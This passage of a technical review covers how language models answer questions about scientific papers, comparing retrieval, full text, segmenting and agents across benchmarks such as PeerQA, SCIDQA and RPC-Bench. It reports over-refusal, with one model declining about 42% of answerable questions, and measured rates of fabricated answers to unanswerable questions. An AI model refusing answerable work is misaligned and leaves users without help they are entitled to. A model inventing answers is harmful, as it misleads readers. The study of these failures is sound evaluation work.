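Every score rises from ten passages to twenty, and again from twenty to the full paper. In the earlier study, GPT-4o's answerability score was 0.525 with ten passages, peaked at 0.571 with 50, and fell to 0.530 with the full text. The two studies used different search programs, so the comparison is rough. One explanation that fits the results is that the extra text hurt GPT-3.5 more than having all the evidence helped it, the two effects roughly cancelled out for GPT-4o, and Qwen3.8-Max reads long documents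 well enough to benefit. *ScholarStack* also found that the model's answer F1 on QASPER was higher with the full text (0.615) than with retrieved passages (0.561).

ScholarStack's own method has a language model turn each paper into short factual statements, each linked to the sentences that support it, and then searches both the statements and the sentences. It did slightly better than retrieving ten ordinary passages, while using 28% fewer tokens, and slightly worse than retrieving twenty. On the language processing papers, it scored higher on answerability than giving the model the full text (0.725 against 0.707), but on the larger group of machine learning papers it scored well below the full text (0.594 against 0.662).

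Qwen3.8-Max is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5, but its ROUGE-L is lower than GPT-3.5's was in the earlier study. The most likely reason is that Qwen3.8-Max phrases or explains its answers differently from the authors.

Even with the gold passages, which the authors had marked, the model declined about 42% of the answerable questions. Its F1 on these questions alone was 0.732. Precision is 1 because there are no unanswerable questions for the model to attempt by mistake, so recall must be 0.732 / (2 − 0.732) = 0.58. Some of the refusals may be excessive caution, but they also agree with the earlier finding that marked passages are often hard to understand alone. A score with gold passages therefore depends on the choice of passages as well as the model's reading.

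### Retrieval against long context

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether long context windows make retrieval unnecessary. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, reviewed nine studies and found conflicting results. One of them, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024), found that full text did better on every test set but cost more. Others found that retrieval did better if the search was good or returned enough passages. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Laitenberger and colleagues describe an early comparison in which Llama 2 70B with a 4,000-token window and retrieved passages matched a version with a 16,000-token window and the full document. Later tests with stronger models reversed that result.

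For their own comparison, Li and colleagues collected 19,188 questions from 12 test sets. They first asked GPT-4o all of them without the documents and dropped those it answered correctly, so that any later correct answer would have to come from the text. In the formula above, they tried to reduce the success rate without evidence to zero. Dropping these questions makes differences between the methods easier to see, since a question the model can answer from memory adds a point to both methods' scores.

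The filter left 13,628 questions, probably including many that GPT-4o could have answered. It removed none of the 2,725 questions from QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about stories and articles. Each question has four options, so guessing would have got about 680 right. GPT-4o must therefore have declined to answer or replied in a form that the scoring rule rejected. The filter also removed only 2% of QASPER's questions. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so the filter would have kept a question if GPT-4o remembered the answer but worded it differently.

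On the remaining questions, the model got 56.3% right with the full text and 49.0% with retrieval. The gap was much smaller for scientific papers. On QASPER, the model answered 884 of 2,674 questions correctly with the full text and 863 with retrieval. But the two methods often succeeded on different questions, with 367 answered correctly by both, 517 only with the full text and 496 only with retrieval. A system that always picked the right method would have got 1,380 right, or 52%, compared with 33% for the full text alone. The possible gain is actually smaller, because exact match can accept one wording of an answer and reject another, which makes the methods look more different than they are.

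The errors also differed. With retrieval, the most common failure was that the search missed the relevant text and the model reported this. With the full text, the model more often misinterpreted the question. For example, when asked whether a set of tweets came from a specific region, it answered "yes" and added that they came from 16 countries.

### Token budget and chunk order

Laitenberger and colleagues show how much accuracy depends on the number of tokens of text the model gets and the order of that text. They ranked chunks with an embedding model and filled the prompt up to a fixed number of tokens. One version ordered the chunks by similarity to the question, and the other kept their original order in the document. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy in percent on 229 multiple-choice questions about documents that average 184,000 tokens.

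| Tokens of retrieved text | By similarity | In document order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 |

The token budget mattered more than the order. Going from 1,500 to 30,000 tokens added 12 points with one order and 17 with the other. Changing the order made little difference at 1,500 tokens and a difference of about 5 points at 30,000. A study that gives its retrieval system a few short chunks can therefore find full text far better, even though a larger budget would have closed much of the gap.

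QuALITY isolates the effect of order even better. Its documents average 5,800 tokens, so a budget of 8,000 tokens covers nearly all of them in full. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the full document and 90.4% with chunks in document order, but only 85.9% with chunks ordered by similarity. The chunks ordered by similarity contained almost the same text as the full document, but shuffled. In some studies, shuffling may account for part of the apparent harm from retrieval.

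These tests used stories, books and articles, and Laitenberger and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to scientific texts. The order of the passages could matter less in a paper, where a paragraph about the participants or the software often makes sense on its own.

Studies also disagree about which search method works best. RAPTOR groups similar chunks, has a language model summarise each group, then summarises the summaries, and searches all of these levels together. Li and colleagues found it the best of six methods, with 38.5% of answers correct compared with 35.5% for the runner-up and 20.4% for BM25, and used it for their main comparison. With BM25, retrieval would presumably have lost to full text by much more. But Laitenberger and colleagues found that RAPTOR did worse than plain chunks at every token budget they tested. Both methods had the same budget each time,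 so RAPTOR could not gain an advantage by supplying more text. They argue that summaries lose information that the original passages keep.

### Question type and choosing a method

Li and colleagues found that giving the model the full text worked best for stories and Wikipedia articles, and for questions that begin with "who", "where" or "which". Retrieval worked about as well as full text for papers and reports, and for "how" questions. It worked better for conversations and for general questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer. They suggest that papers suit retrieval because they have clear sections.

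These patterns are not very stable. Retrieval's advantage for conversations comes largely from 158 questions, where retrieval got 38 exactly right and full text got 14. When the researchers also counted which of two inexact answers was closer to the reference, full text was slightly ahead, by 65 questions to 58. Chen and colleagues, drawing on LaRA and other benchmarks, give almost the opposite advice about texts, recommending full text for well-structured documents such as financial reports and retrieval for loosely structured ones such as novels. There is more agreement about tasks. In their summary, full text is better for comparisons and complex reasoning, while retrieval is better for finding single facts and recognising that a document doesn't contain the answer.

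Whether retrieval or full text works better also depends on the size of the model. On LaRA, where answers are scored from 0 to 4, Chen and colleagues found that the small Qwen3-1.7B averaged 2.70 with retrieval and 2.13 with full text. The much larger Qwen3-235B did slightly better with full text, averaging 3.46 against 3.32 with retrieval. Retrieval will therefore tend to score higher in studies that use small models, much as it did in the first PeerQA experiments.

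Some researchers no longer look for one best method and instead have a model choose between retrieval and the full text for each question. Self-Route, which the 2024 study introduced, tries retrieval first and switches to the full text if the model labels the question unanswerable from the passages. A weakness is that the model may give a partial answer from the passages instead of triggering the switch. Pre-Route, a newer method from Chen and colleagues, chooses before any search. A model receives the question, the document's title, type and length, and a short extract from its beginning, then works through a list of considerations, such as whether the answer is likely to be in one place or scattered.

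When Qwen3-235B both answered the questions and chose between retrieval and full text, Pre-Route scored 3.47, as good as using the full text every time, but used it for only 29% of questions. Self-Route scored 3.39 and used the full text for 41%. Pre-Route's choices were only moderately good. Chen and colleagues count a choice as right if it gives the better answer, or if it picks retrieval, which uses less text, when the answers are equally good. Pre-Route was right 72% of the time by this measure, compared with 66% for always choosing retrieval.

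For a single paper, the savings are small. Chen and colleagues put the cost of a choice by the large model at about a tenth of a cent, compared with 2.8 cents for reading 100,000 tokens. But an average PeerQA paper is less than an eighth of that length, so reading it in full would cost about a third of a cent. The choice alone would then cost about a third as much as giving the model the whole paper, or about a twentieth as much if made by a much smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained to choose.

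## Giving the model the whole paper, and what to do when it does not fit

The full-text setup has no search step that could miss the evidence. But the model still gets only what a conversion program extracted from the PDF, which is often less than a person sees on the page.

### What conversion loses

A PDF mostly records where to draw each character. It usually doesn't record which characters make up a sentence, a table or an equation, so the conversion program has to work this out. GROBID reads the characters stored in the file, which makes it fast and accurate for ordinary text. According to *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026), it is less reliable on pages with figures and tables, which can break up the reading order or spill into neighbouring paragraphs.

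Converted text normally includes a figure's caption but not the figure. In their SCIDQA experiments, Singh and colleagues gave the models the captions but not the figures, although 7% of the questions depend on a figure. Another 11% need a second paper, which the researchers didn't supply. The prompt therefore lacked something the model needed for up to 18% of the questions.

Converting a paper to text often keeps a table's numbers but loses its layout. In PeerQA's table of search results, for example, BM25 has an MRR of 0.429 and a recall of 0.639, with blank cells for the versions with titles. If the conversion program drops the blank cells, 0.639 moves one column to the left and looks like an MRR. *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025) tested how well several programs find tables. On preprints, Docling had an F1 of 0.70, GROBID 0.33 and PDFPlumber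 0.09. On another set of papers, Docling reached 0.96 and GROBID 0.61, so performance depends on the papers as well as the program.

Equations are even harder to convert. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) concludes that no public program consistently converts PDFs to text without errors, especially when they contain mathematics. It also notes that a large collection used to train language models has 8.1 million papers converted from PDF, mostly with the help of GROBID, and only 1.5 million with the authors' source files. A model may therefore have learned a paper from a damaged copy too.

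Appendices and supplements can go missing because journals often publish them as separate files. About 10% of SCIDQA's questions need one. The tester also has to pick the right version of the paper. Singh and colleagues compared the first and final versions of 576 papers and found that the number of tables had changed in 55% of them.

A text-only test can therefore include questions whose evidence the model never received. As in the retrieval setup, the test then marks a model wrong for correctly replying that its text doesn't contain the answer. If the model gives the right answer anyway, it must have used memory, a guess or a hint. Suppose conversion destroys the evidence for 15 of 100 questions, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 85 and 20% of these 15. It scores 71%, and a perfect conversion program would raise that to 80% without any change to the model. Testers can look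 for these questions by searching the converted text for the evidence, as PeerQA's developers did when they left out questions whose marked passages GROBID had lost.

Some tasks are less sensitive to the choice of conversion program. *CroissantMiner* (2026) had two models extract facts about datasets from 30 papers, using three conversion programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.564 and 0.573 with all three, and GPT-5.4 between 0.532 and 0.541. But these scores average over many kinds of facts. Docling's default settings remove page headers and footers, where papers usually print the venue and year, and replace equations with placeholders. A model can't answer questions about the missing content from the converted text, even if the average score barely changes. In one paper, Docling turned the letters into decorative symbols, and Sonnet 4.6 refused to process the result.

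### Cutting the paper down or into segments

The simplest way to handle a paper longer than the context window is to truncate it, keeping as much as fits and dropping the rest. Testers usually keep the beginning, which favours questions about the introduction and methods and makes questions about the appendix unanswerable.

Some testers instead drop the middle, because models have often used the middle of a long text poorly. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) objects that text can be hard to use and still contain the answer. It also warns against treating a score on truncated text as a measure of how length affects the model. Truncation shortens the prompt, which may help, but it can also remove the evidence, and the score combines the two effects.

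Segment-and-select gives the model the whole paper, one part at a time. Suppose a paper has 12,000 tokens and the model's context window holds 4,000. If the instructions and question take up 150 tokens and the answer takes up 350, that leaves 3,500 for each segment of the paper. Three segments would hold at most 10,500 tokens, so the tester needs four, for instance of 3,000 tokens each.

The model answers the question once from each segment. A selector, which can be the same model or a different one, then gets the question and the four candidate answers and picks one. The candidates take up at most 1,400 tokens, so this prompt fits easily. For the question about which tool PeerQA's authors used to extract the text of the articles, the candidates might look like this:

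| Segment | Relevant content | Candidate answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How the authors collected the reviews | They used a language model to extract and rewrite the reviewers' questions. |
| 2 | The sentence about GROBID | GROBID |
| 3 | None | The text doesn't say. |
| 4 | A remark about future work | They relied on PDF extraction tools and expect better ones to improve the results. |

A careful selector will pick "GROBID", but its instructions can make that less likely. Singh and colleagues, who used this method for models with short context windows, asked for the most comprehensive answer. That could favor the candidates from segments 1 and 4, which are longer and sound more complete.

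The method also fails when the evidence is in different segments. Suppose a paper gives the number of questions with marked evidence (414) in segment 2 and the number used in the experiments (383) in segment 4. A model given both numbers can work out that the authors left out 31 questions. With segment-and-select, no candidate contains that answer, and the selector can only pick from the candidates. Overlapping the segments keeps a sentence at the boundary from being cut in two, but doesn't help with facts that are several pages apart.

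The model may also give a confident answer from a segment that doesn't contain the evidence. Suppose it does this 25% of the time, and only one of the four segments has the evidence. The chance of at least one false candidate from the other three is 1 − 0.75³ = 58%. If the model answers correctly from the right segment 80% of the time, and the selector picks the correct candidate 70% of the time when there is also a false one, the final accuracy is 0.8 × (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.7) = 66%, compared with 80% if the tester had given the model only the right segment. A longer paper has more segments and so tends to produce more false candidates.

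Finally, the selector may be stronger than the model under test. Singh and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B choose among answers from much weaker models. A strong selector may have memorised the paper, or learned enough about the field to recognise the most likely answer, so part of the final score may reflect the selector's ability. A tester can measure that part by having the weaker model choose among its own answers, or by comparing the selector's choices with random ones. The share of questions with at least one correct candidate is the highest score any selector could have reached.

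### Summaries and agents

A tester can also have the model summarise each segment and then answer from all the summaries. Four 700-token summaries total 2,800 tokens, which fits in the same 4,000-token window. Unlike segment-and-select, this method can combine the 414 from one segment with the 383 from another, as long as the summaries include both numbers. But a general summary of a methods section may well leave out the name of a conversion tool. Showing the model the question before it summarises helps, though the model still has to pick out the details that matter before it has seen the other segments.

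Agents avoid fixed segments by choosing what to read. They can call tools, such as a search or a command that opens part of a document, and use the results to choose the next step. In Wang and colleagues' design, the model writes a thought, calls a tool, receives the output, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. For our question, it might search for "PDF", open section 3.1, find GROBID and stop.

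Small models are often bad at searching a paper for an answer. Wang and colleagues describe models that correctly conclude that the answer is in another section but then repeat the same search, or that keep searching after they have found enough. Their method, PaperGuide, trains a model to write a short plan and then follow it. They report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way performs about as well as models with 32 billion parameters.

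That comparison depends partly on how they score efficiency. One of their measures multiplies accuracy by the square root of 1 − *I*/*I*max, where *I* is the average number of steps and *I*max is the most allowed. An agent with 40% accuracy that uses half of its allowed steps scores 40 × √0.5 = 28.3, while one with 36% accuracy that uses a fifth scores 32.2. The larger models also answered from ordinary retrieved passages, while PaperGuide had more elaborate search tools, so the plan isn't the only difference. Compared with a standard training method on the same small models, PaperGuide raised accuracy by only 0.5% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 1.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

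An agent's score depends on both how well it finds the relevant passages and how well it reads them. But a tester can see from its records which passages it opened. If the agent names GROBID without having opened a passage that mentions it, the answer didn't come from the paper's text.

### When the paper fits but the model uses it poorly

"Lost in the Middle" (2023) showed that a model can miss information well within its context window. Liu and colleagues gave models a set of documents, only one of which held the answer, and changed that document's position. According to *Self-Describing Structured Data with Dual-Layer Guidance* (2026), accuracy was highest when the answer was at the beginning or end and much lower when it was in the middle. This was true of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.3, and of models built for long inputs.

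*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. It used 20 documents per question and put the one with the answer in first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last place. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, but only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Gaps this small may be partly due to chance, since the best of five scores will be above the worst even if position has no effect. The gap was sometimes larger in other languages, for example 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. These figures are for models answering without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues found that position has almost no effect on models that reason at length before they answer.

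A long input can also lower accuracy when the position of the evidence isn't the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short tasks that models could already do and split each into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and essays on other subjects in between. In a separate test of whether a model could still find the evidence, they asked it to recite the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with the short prompt.

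The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could use only the evidence and the question. The remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows accuracy in percent with masked filler.

| Model and task | No filler | 15,000 tokens | 30,000 tokens |
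|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding three numbers from a list | 97.0 | 73.0 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 86.1 | 81.8 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 62.8 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B, adding three numbers from a list | 66.0 | 47.0 | 32.0 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 64.5 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple choice | 53.8 | 42.8 | 42.0 |

The middle column is the most relevant here because 15,000 tokens is only a little longer than an average paper. Du and colleagues think the cause is a bias from training that depends on the positions of tokens. Both models are small, and the larger ones in the study did better. With 15,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 8.5 points on the mathematics problems but only 0.3 on multiple choice and nothing on the other two tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 8.6 points on the mathematics problems.

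These results also suggest a way to help weaker models. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then gave it a new prompt with only that evidence and the question. On mathematics problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without the essays, so shortening the prompt doesn't explain the whole gain. The method only works if the model can find the evidence, which was easy in this test because the evidence was in one piece at the start.

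### Fabricated answers in longer inputs

A long input might also make a model more likely to invent an answer when the text doesn't contain one. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested this with documents that a program generated from a database. Since the database defines everything in the documents, the tester knows which people and facts don't appear in them. Some questions were about people or things that don't appear in the documents, and others were about details that a particular document leaves out. Any specific answer to either kind of question counts as fabricated.

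Roig tested 35 models with downloadable weights at 32,000 tokens, 26 of them at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. For a selection of models, the table shows the percentage of these questions for which each model fabricated an answer, at the randomness setting that gave it the lowest rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | – |
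| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5 | 56.7 | – |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 models and fell for 7, and the median change was about 4 percentage points. Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with length, which describes some models at 200,000 tokens well, but not most of the results at 128,000. The choice of model mattered much more than length. At 32,000 tokens, the median model fabricated about 25% of the time, the same rate as in the segment-and-select example above.

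Models that were good at finding facts could still make up answers. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document, but it fabricated answers to about half of the unanswerable questions. A test needs to include unanswerable questions to detect this problem.

Roig's shortest input is nearly three times as long as an average paper, so the study doesn't measure how often models fabricate answers about a single paper. Its longer inputs also contain more documents, and so more names and numbers that a model could confuse.

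### Do the strongest models still have this problem?

For one paper of average length, the text's length and the position of the relevant passage probably have little effect on how well the strongest models of late 2026 answer questions. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 showed only small position effects, and Qwen3.8-Max did better on PeerQA with the full text than with retrieved passages. But none of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, so this is an inference from older or weaker models.

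Published results for leading models mostly cover inputs much longer than one paper. The website Agentpedia gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can follow connections through a long list of links. Its F1 score was 91.1 with 256,000 tokens (about 22 average papers) and 79.4 with a million (about 85). In mid-2026, a leading model therefore still did worse with longer inputs at these lengths.

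*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did find large effects of position at 8,000 tokens. The researchers placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of other text. When the other text consisted of solved problems, four recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, solved between 90% and 98% of the target problems in the middle. When it consisted of unsolved problems, they solved only 44% to 78% of the target problems in the middle, compared with at least 98% at the end.

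This is not much like asking about a paper, because the whole task was in the middle of other problems that looked just like it, and the models may have had trouble telling which one to solve. Among the five older models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought the four newer models back to between 96% and 100%. These results are a reason to put the question after the paper, particularly if the paper itself contains lists of questions, as papers about question answering often do.

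Zhang and colleagues also found that the main results tables developers published with four recent models included none of seven well-known families of long-context tests. Users who want to know how position or length affects a new model will often have to test it themselves.

### RPC-Bench and reading from page images

*RPC-Bench* tests whole-paper reading with real papers. Like SCIDQA, it takes its questions from peer reviews and its answers from the authors' replies. Language models rewrote these exchanges as questions and answers, and four annotators checked about 15,000 of them. The final test has 2,787 questions on 200 papers. About a quarter ask whether a claim is true, and the rest are open-ended.

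The researchers tested 28 models, giving some the paper as text, some images of its pages and some retrieved passages. LLM judges rated each open answer for correctness and completeness. The main score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Text | Page images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | 54.3 |
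| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 | 56.3 | 20.2 |

GPT-5's score of 68.2 means that a typical answer earned a little over two thirds of the available points. It isn't the percentage of questions answered correctly, because the judges gave partial credit. *RPC-Bench* also reports a score of 37.5 for GPT-5 after a penalty for wordiness. That lower score is a poor measure of comprehension, because the prompt allowed answers of up to 3,000 characters. GPT-5's answers averaged 1,717 characters, about twice the length of the authors' answers.

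The judges may be biased. The researchers compared three candidate judges with human ratings and used the two that agreed best. By their figures these were Gemini 3 and GPT-5, so GPT-5 graded its own answers. The candidates ranked models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of about 0.92, but were much less reliable at predicting which of two answers a person would prefer.

Every model in the table did worse with page images than with text. *RPC-Bench* attributes this to the detail lost when a model compresses an image, but the models also got different amounts of the paper. The text version had the whole paper, unless it was too long for the model's window, while the image version had only the first 15 pages. Many machine learning papers put extra experiments and settings in an appendix after page 15, and the annotators kept questions whose answers were anywhere in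 the final version.

In the published examples, the model may have misread a page, or the relevant page may not have been in the prompt. When asked for the settings used to fine-tune a model, GPT-5 answered correctly from the text, but from the images it gave a rank of 64 instead of 32 and the wrong learning rate. It also correctly reported from the text what happened when the researchers removed a threshold, but from the images it said the paper doesn't study a threshold. Giving the model the same 15 pages as text and as images would separate the two causes.

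Page images can also help. One question asks how some animations look when the researchers leave out a training stage. Given the page images, GPT-5 correctly answered that watermarks from the training data appear. Given the text instead, it mainly explained why leaving out the stage causes problems. A tester could give the model both, so that it has exact numbers from the text and the figures from the images.

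Small models still do poorly when given the whole paper. Qwen3-8B scored 35.3 with the text, about half GPT-5's score. Training it on *RPC-Bench*'s other questions made its answers much more concise but left this score almost unchanged at 35.2. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may score higher.

### What still doesn't fit

An average paper takes up about 1% of a million-token window, but some reading tasks exceed the window, such as those involving large supplements. A spreadsheet with 50,000 rows of 30 tokens each comes to 1.5 million tokens, more than a hundred times the length of an average paper. For a question about such a file, letting the model run a program on the data makes more sense than putting the rows in the prompt.

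Theses usually fit into the largest windows but not into smaller ones. At 1,500 pages per million tokens, a 300-page thesis has about 200,000 tokens, which is too long for a model with a 128,000-token window. At that length, all 11 models that Roig tested fabricated answers at least 10% of the time. Memory can also be a limit. Singh and colleagues had to split papers for several models with 128,000-token windows because the full prompt didn't fit into their available memory.

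Collections of papers are the most common case of text that does not fit. A review of 200 average papers would need about 2.3 million tokens, and models may do better reading even a smaller collection that fits one paper at a time. Tan and D’Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, had two models extract findings from studies in five fields, either from each paper separately or from several papers in one long prompt. The models did moderately well at single facts, such as sample size, but almost never got a complete finding right, with the correct variables, statistical method and effect size. The long prompt made this worse. Typical errors were swapping cause and outcome, or attaching a number to the wrong analysis.

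If the model reads each paper separately, it can't mix up two studies, and a program can then combine the results. But the model can still make errors on a single paper, and Tan and D'Souza found that even small errors made the combined statistics unreliable.

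## Putting the same questions through several setups

Putting the same questions through every setup lets a tester measure how much the supplied text changes a model's score, because the questions, reference answers and scoring rule stay the same. If a model instead gets 40% on one test without the paper and 60% on a different test with it, any of those three could explain the difference. The tester can also compare the answers question by question to see which ones changed, which the total scores don't show. Running every setup is now cheap. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, asking 200 questions, each with a paper of average length attached, costs about $19 for the input, and the other setups cost far less.

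### Comparing answers one question at a time

Suppose a model answers 200 questions twice, once from the question alone and once with the full text.

| | Right without the paper | Wrong without the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the paper | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong with the paper | 10 | 60 |

The model gets 130 questions right with the paper (65%) and 90 without it (45%), so the context gain is 20 points. The largest possible gain was 55 points, since the model already had 45% right, so it achieved 20 / 55 = 0.36 of the possible gain. This share is useful for comparing models that know different amounts. A model that goes from 80% to 90% has a context gain of only 10 points, but that is half of its possible gain.

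McNemar's test, a standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, checks whether a gain could be due to chance. It leaves out the 140 questions that had the same result both times. If the paper made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly between gains and losses. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here (50 − 10)² / (50 + 10) = 26.7. Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 26.7 less than once in a million.

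Reusing the questions also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% confidence interval for the context gain runs from about 13 to 27 points. If the tester had used 200 questions for one setup and 200 different ones for the other, the same percentages would give an interval of about 10 to 30 points.

Very different results can have the same totals. In each row below, the model scores 65% with the paper and 45% without it.

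| Right both ways | Only with the paper | Only without it | Never | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 40.0 |
| 80 | 50 | 10 | 60 | 26.7 |
| 30 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the model answers 90 questions correctly without the paper but misses 60 of those when it has the paper. That would be a serious fault in a tool for reading papers, but a tester who looked only at the totals would miss it.

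Some losses happen by chance. If a model guesses at random on 40 yes-or-no questions in both setups, we would expect it to get ten right in both, ten right only with the paper, ten right only without it and ten wrong in both. In the first example, guessing like this could explain all ten losses, and ten of the 50 gains would be luck too. The lucky gains and losses cancel out in the context gain, but the tester shouldn't count all 50 gains as evidence of reading. Running each setup several times shows which results are stable. The remaining losses are worth checking one by one, because irrelevant text may have led the model to a wrong answer, the PDF conversion may have damaged the evidence, or the reference answer may be wrong.

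McNemar's test assumes that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions come from only 20 papers, one badly converted PDF can change ten results at once, and the test will overstate how certain the result is. A common remedy is to draw whole papers at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the gain, doing this thousands of times to see how much the gain varies. If answers are scored from 0 to 100 instead of marked right or wrong, the tester can average the differences between the two setups' scores on each question.

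With all four setups, a question can have 16 patterns of right and wrong answers. These are some of the most useful ones:

| Question only | Title and abstract | Retrieved passages | Full text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Right | The question doesn't require the paper |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right | The abstract has the answer or helps the model recall it |
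| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | The model found the answer in the body of the paper |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search missed the evidence |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model overlooked or misread the evidence in the longer text |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Poor passages misled the model or made it decline to answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The question is too hard, the evidence is missing or the reference is wrong |

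A single question can fit a pattern by chance, so the counts matter more than any one case. If 30 of 200 questions fit the fourth row, for example, the tester should improve the search before looking for a better model.

### How SCIDQA's questions came about

SCIDQA, from 2024, is an early test with all four setups. Singh and colleagues started with 11,400 papers submitted to the machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, which publish their reviews. They found 18,658 discussions containing questions and answers, and used Google's PaLM model to extract 26,085 question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers then went through 7,000 of the pairs and kept 2,937.

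The two researchers kept questions that a reader could answer from the paper, such as how the authors calculated a quantity in an equation. They dropped requests to correct typing errors, questions about the authors' opinions, and questions that seemed to need new experiments. They agreed on 85% of the 200 pairs they both checked.

The researchers rewrote the remaining pairs. Reviewers address the authors as "you" and the authors call themselves "we", so the researchers changed both to the third person. They added context from the review where a question made no sense alone. They also replaced citation numbers with neutral labels and listed the cited works after the question, because a model could otherwise have searched the paper for a number such as [12] and copied the sentence around it.

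The answers average 105 words, far more than in QASPER or QASA. Many explain a choice or a result, so there are many ways to write a good one.

For the retrieval setup, Singh and colleagues cut each paragraph into chunks of up to ten sentences, with one sentence of overlap. BM25 ranked the chunks, and the top three went into the prompt, so the model received at most 30 sentences of the paper. In the full-text setup, GPT-4o received the whole paper in one prompt, while most of the open models answered from segments and a selector picked one answer. The researchers first did three runs, found no significant differences, and reported a single run.

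### SCIDQA's results

Singh and colleagues released the paper in the conference proceedings and as a preprint that adds newer models such as GPT-4o. The preprint's main score is the average of six numbers, all meant to run from 0 to 100: the mean of three ROUGE scores, BLEURT, BERTScore, and one rating from each of three LLM judges. The judges compared each answer with the reference and rated its relevance, accuracy, completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o was one of the judges, so it also graded its own answers.

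| GPT-4o's score | Question only | Title and abstract | Retrieved passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 9.0 | 11.7 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| BLEURT | 42.6 | 42.3 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| BERTScore | 49.1 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Average of the three judges | 63.4 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| Average of all six | 48.5 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 54.0 |

Retrieval tripled GPT-4o's ROUGE score, but the judges rated its answers about ten points lower than those it gave without the paper. One possible reason is that the three retrieved chunks often didn't contain the evidence, so GPT-4o gave a short or partial answer in the paper's own words. Such an answer could easily share more words with the authors' reply than a long one written from general knowledge, and still be less complete.

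The full text raised GPT-4o's average across all six scores by 5.5 points, but 2.9 of those points came from ROUGE and only 1.7 from the three judges combined. The judges' average was also just 0.7 points higher with the full text than with the title and abstract. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on the papers and can recall what it needs. General knowledge or lenient judging could have the same effect, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. But the researchers released the models' answers, so others could compare them question by question.

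The next table gives the six-score average for several models.

| Model | Question only | Title and abstract | Retrieved passages | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 50.6 | 46.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.2 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.7 | 47.1 | 45.1 | 41.4 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 43.3 | 39.7 | 40.7 | 30.1 |
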